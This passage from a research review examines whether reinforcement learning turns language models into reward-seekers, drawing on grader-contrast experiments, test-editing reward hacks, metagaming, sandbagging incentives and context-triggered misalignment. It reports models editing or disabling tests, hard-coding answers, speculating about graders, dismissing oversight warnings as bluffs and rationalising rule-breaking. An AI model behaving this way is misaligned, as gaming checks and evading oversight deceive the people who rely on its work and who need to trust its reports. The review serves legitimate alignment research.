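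The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. It broke the promise less often after reading that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may have already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all drew attention to promises and honesty.

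The late checkpoint might also just remember the documents better. On ten of the task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's mentioned a preference from the documents, compared with 11% of the late checkpoint's. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability in each comparison. But this check is weaker evidence than that probability suggests, because on those ten sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

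These results support the view that reinforcement learning can move a model toward aiming at its training signal. They also count against Turner's expectation that it usually won't, although Turner hadn't analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

These results give weaker support to the argument from variety. The late checkpoint had more training than the early one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more training from that of more varied tasks. The trend comes from a single training run, and it would also fit a near tie between motives that longer training gradually resolves.

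A motive narrower than reward-seeking could also explain much of the result. The documents describe a grader of computer code, and the tests all involve programming or resemble tests of alignment. A model could show the same gaps if its motive when writing code was to satisfy whatever graded it, and it had other motives in conversation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

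### Training a model to cheat

Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks where automatic tests decided the reward. Both learned to avoid doing the tasks by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

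The documents about coding style never mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to write more list comprehensions because a grader liked them. Learning to cheat therefore seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to please graders, which fits Mallen and Shlegeris's account of how general motives gain influence.

Programming tasks scored by automatic tests come close to having a single scoring rule, yet training on them still made gpt-oss-120b much more sensitive to graders. This complicates the argument from variety, because it suggests that a model may develop general motives even when trained on only a handful of scoring rules. However, gpt-oss-120b had already been through OpenAI's own training, so its sensitivity may not have come from these tasks alone.

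The cheating wasn't tied to one method either. After the fine-tuning on documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files only 2% of the time, no more often than the original. But 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original, it still passed a test that can only be passed by cheating. It did this by writing programs that treated the test's input as a special case.

Both models learned to cheat, but the gap grew by 53 points in gpt-oss-120b and by 13 in the other model. Starting tendencies may explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader before training. Two other explanations are possible. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more fully, and the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on a model from another company.

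### What models write about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined o3's written reasoning over the same stretch of training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering what hidden tests will check. Metagaming became more common both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

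Incentives affected this reasoning. In one test, the model learns that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a possible reason to do badly on purpose. As training progressed, o3 wrote more in this test about being evaluated. There was no similar increase when Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the rule so that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

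Metagaming is good evidence that knowledge about graders is useful on many kinds of task, as the first view requires, but weaker evidence about what o3 was aiming at. Successful cheating remained very rare across the training tasks, so frequent rewards for cheating are unlikely to explain why the model thought about graders more. Working out what hidden tests will check can also help an honest programmer. A model can also think about what a grader will reward and then do something else, and in some tests the rate of misaligned actions hardly changed overall even as metagaming increased.

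A model can also be aware of a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues summarize results that Anthropic published in 2026 about two of its models. Software monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of graders, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

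The Fable result bears on step 2 of the argument from variety, that a signal-seeker does best. If a model scores lower when it can't represent its grader properly, that representation was probably helping it get reward. But the intervention could also have disrupted other useful abilities, and a drop in reward doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or used its knowledge of the grader for some other purpose.

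### Before and after safety training

The o3 checkpoints were not the model that OpenAI released, which had also had safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give rates for the late checkpoint and the released model on three tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a programming task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
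| Answering questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Reporting records that break a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Later training barely affected metagaming in the first test, made both metagaming and misaligned actions more common in the second, and nearly eliminated both in the third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the improvement in the third test means that o3 had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or that it had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

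A smaller experiment on the same training run had similar results. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the prompt tells the model to give one kind of number but contains a hint that the grader will reward another. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone. In some cases it followed the hint even when the prompt said this would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would read its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

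This looks like the behavior of a model that wants reward for its own sake. A commenter on the toy environment argued that it probably was, because a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for so little gain. Someone replied that a schemer might not see much risk, since it could reasonably expect that getting caught in a trivial exercise wouldn't lead its developers to retrain it heavily enough to remove its real goal. That person still doubted that o3 had a coherent long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but thought tests couldn't settle what kind of reward-seeker it was.

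The contrastive test by Højmark and colleagues can distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that follows its developers' wishes, but not from a schemer. This is because they count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

An "honest test", which credibly offers the model a reward for doing something harmful, could in principle tell those two apart. But the late o3 checkpoint responded to almost any mention of reward by speculating at length about the exercise's real purpose, so it would be hard to know whether it had believed the offer.

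### Motives that appear only in some contexts

Other experiments have produced models whose behavior changes sharply with context, as a kludge's would. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it sometimes did when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

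When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mix of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, 22% of its answers were misaligned if the prompt asked for them in a format that resembled code. Without that format, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Follow-up training on 10,000 helpful conversations alone didn't fully solve the problem. Models could look aligned on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

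These experiments show that a network can learn an exception and keep it separate from how it behaves elsewhere. This supports the second view, that a collection of narrow motives can survive training, although the models learned from fixed examples and reward played no part. The word "narrow" can also mislead, because the cue that set off the behavior was narrow but the misbehavior went well beyond poisonous recipes and insecure code.

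A related result comes from reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had been further trained on human feedback. This resembles Mallen and Shlegeris's example of a model that exploited grading flaws when writing code but behaved as intended in chat. In both cases, ordinary conversation would give a misleading impression of the model's motives.

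In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether good starting tendencies can survive reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite. They first trained a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems but still discouraged it from answering the same requests in plain language.

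The rules delayed the harmful answers but didn't prevent them. After 60 steps, the models with rules gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests written as mathematics, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. The delay was about as long for a model trained without the rule against harm, so it didn't come from that rule in particular. Geodesic's toy model had similarly predicted that a favorable start would slow the rewarded behavior but not prevent it.

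In 92% of the harmful answers from the models with rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34%. These excuses look like Mallen and Shlegeris's case in which training changes a model's beliefs but not its motive, although a model could also produce them after the motive had lost its influence.

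In the second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with rules also learned to cheat. But they still cheated less than the original model on a different kind of task. For example, a prompt might ask for a thank-you note and say the score depends on how often words like "grateful" appear.

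So reward outweighed the starting tendencies on tasks like those in training, but the tendencies kept some influence on other tasks. The first result is evidence against the stronger version of the third view, on which starting tendencies can outweigh differences in score. The second supports the weaker version, and also the idea that a model can keep its main motive and learn exceptions. The programming tasks were all of one broad kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would have kept any influence if training had rewarded cheating on many kinds of task.

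### Fixed habits and flexible pursuit

In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested the same way, according to Højmark and colleagues. One critic of the reward-seeking interpretation used Sol almost every day and couldn't recall seeing it cheat. The critic accepted the test results but argued that they describe how models behave when a task, unlike many ordinary requests, looks like a graded exercise with a clear goal and something that will score the result.

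The critic distinguishes fixed habits from flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a fixed habit keeps doing what once earned reward, even after learning that it no longer serves any purpose, while a model that pursues reward changes its behavior when it learns that something else would score better. For example, Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that may have pleased a grader during training. If a user objects to them, Fable can explain accurately why they don't work on this person and then keep using them. A model trying to please the user, or a grader that cared about the user's satisfaction, would stop.

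If this is right, much of the irritating behavior that people attribute to reward-seeking is better described as a kludge of habits. That would support the second view. It would also give some support to the third view, because these habits depend on what training happened to reinforce earlier and persist when the reward is gone.

The evidence for the critic's account is mostly personal experience. In one informal comparison, the critic found that Claude models given a numerical score to improve fixated on the number and exploited its flaws. When the critic instead described the same criteria without a score, the results were much closer to what the critic wanted. This fits the idea that a visible score brings out reward-seeking, but it wasn't a controlled experiment.

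One of the researchers behind the o3 work replied that the critic's thesis was wrong and that evidence against it was accumulating across many models. The researcher said that other users regularly see models cheat in everyday programming, and that the contrastive test shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The critic answered that they had already accepted this last point in the essay, and that their main claim was about which contexts bring out the behavior. The researcher thought this claim was far weaker than the one the essay had seemed to make.

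The contrastive test rules out a fixed habit as the explanation for its largest effects. A model that broke promises out of habit would break them equally often whatever it believed about the grader, so its gap would be zero. In the late o3 checkpoint the gap was 78 points. The toy environment is also evidence against a fixed habit, which is unlikely to include decoding a hint written in Brainfuck. But in both tests o3's tasks looked like graded exercises, where the critic also expects flexible pursuit, so neither tests the claim about ordinary use.

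A commenter suggested that the important difference might be how long a model works without supervision. Graded exercises tend to be long and unsupervised, while in everyday use a person often checks in every few minutes. The commenter had left models to work for hours on getting a few hundred tests to pass, and found that they had disabled some tests and hard-coded the expected answers for others. Since grading and long unsupervised work usually go together, we can't tell from everyday experience which one matters.

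The critic and the researcher also disagreed about why Sol is good at open-ended software design. The critic thought Sol had learned to program from tasks with clear scores and applied that skill in conversations about design, without the urge to find a grader. The researcher suspected that companies train for good design directly, by having one model grade another's work against model-written criteria.

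Such grading could involve many scoring rules, so the argument from variety might imply that it would produce reward-seekers. Another commenter expected the opposite, because a model can't easily guess what the grader will reward when the criteria are complicated and the prompts are realistic. The simplest way to score well may then be to do what a sensible user would want. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training copies of one model for equally long on different numbers of scoring rules. None of the experiments on o3, gpt-oss or Kimi did this.
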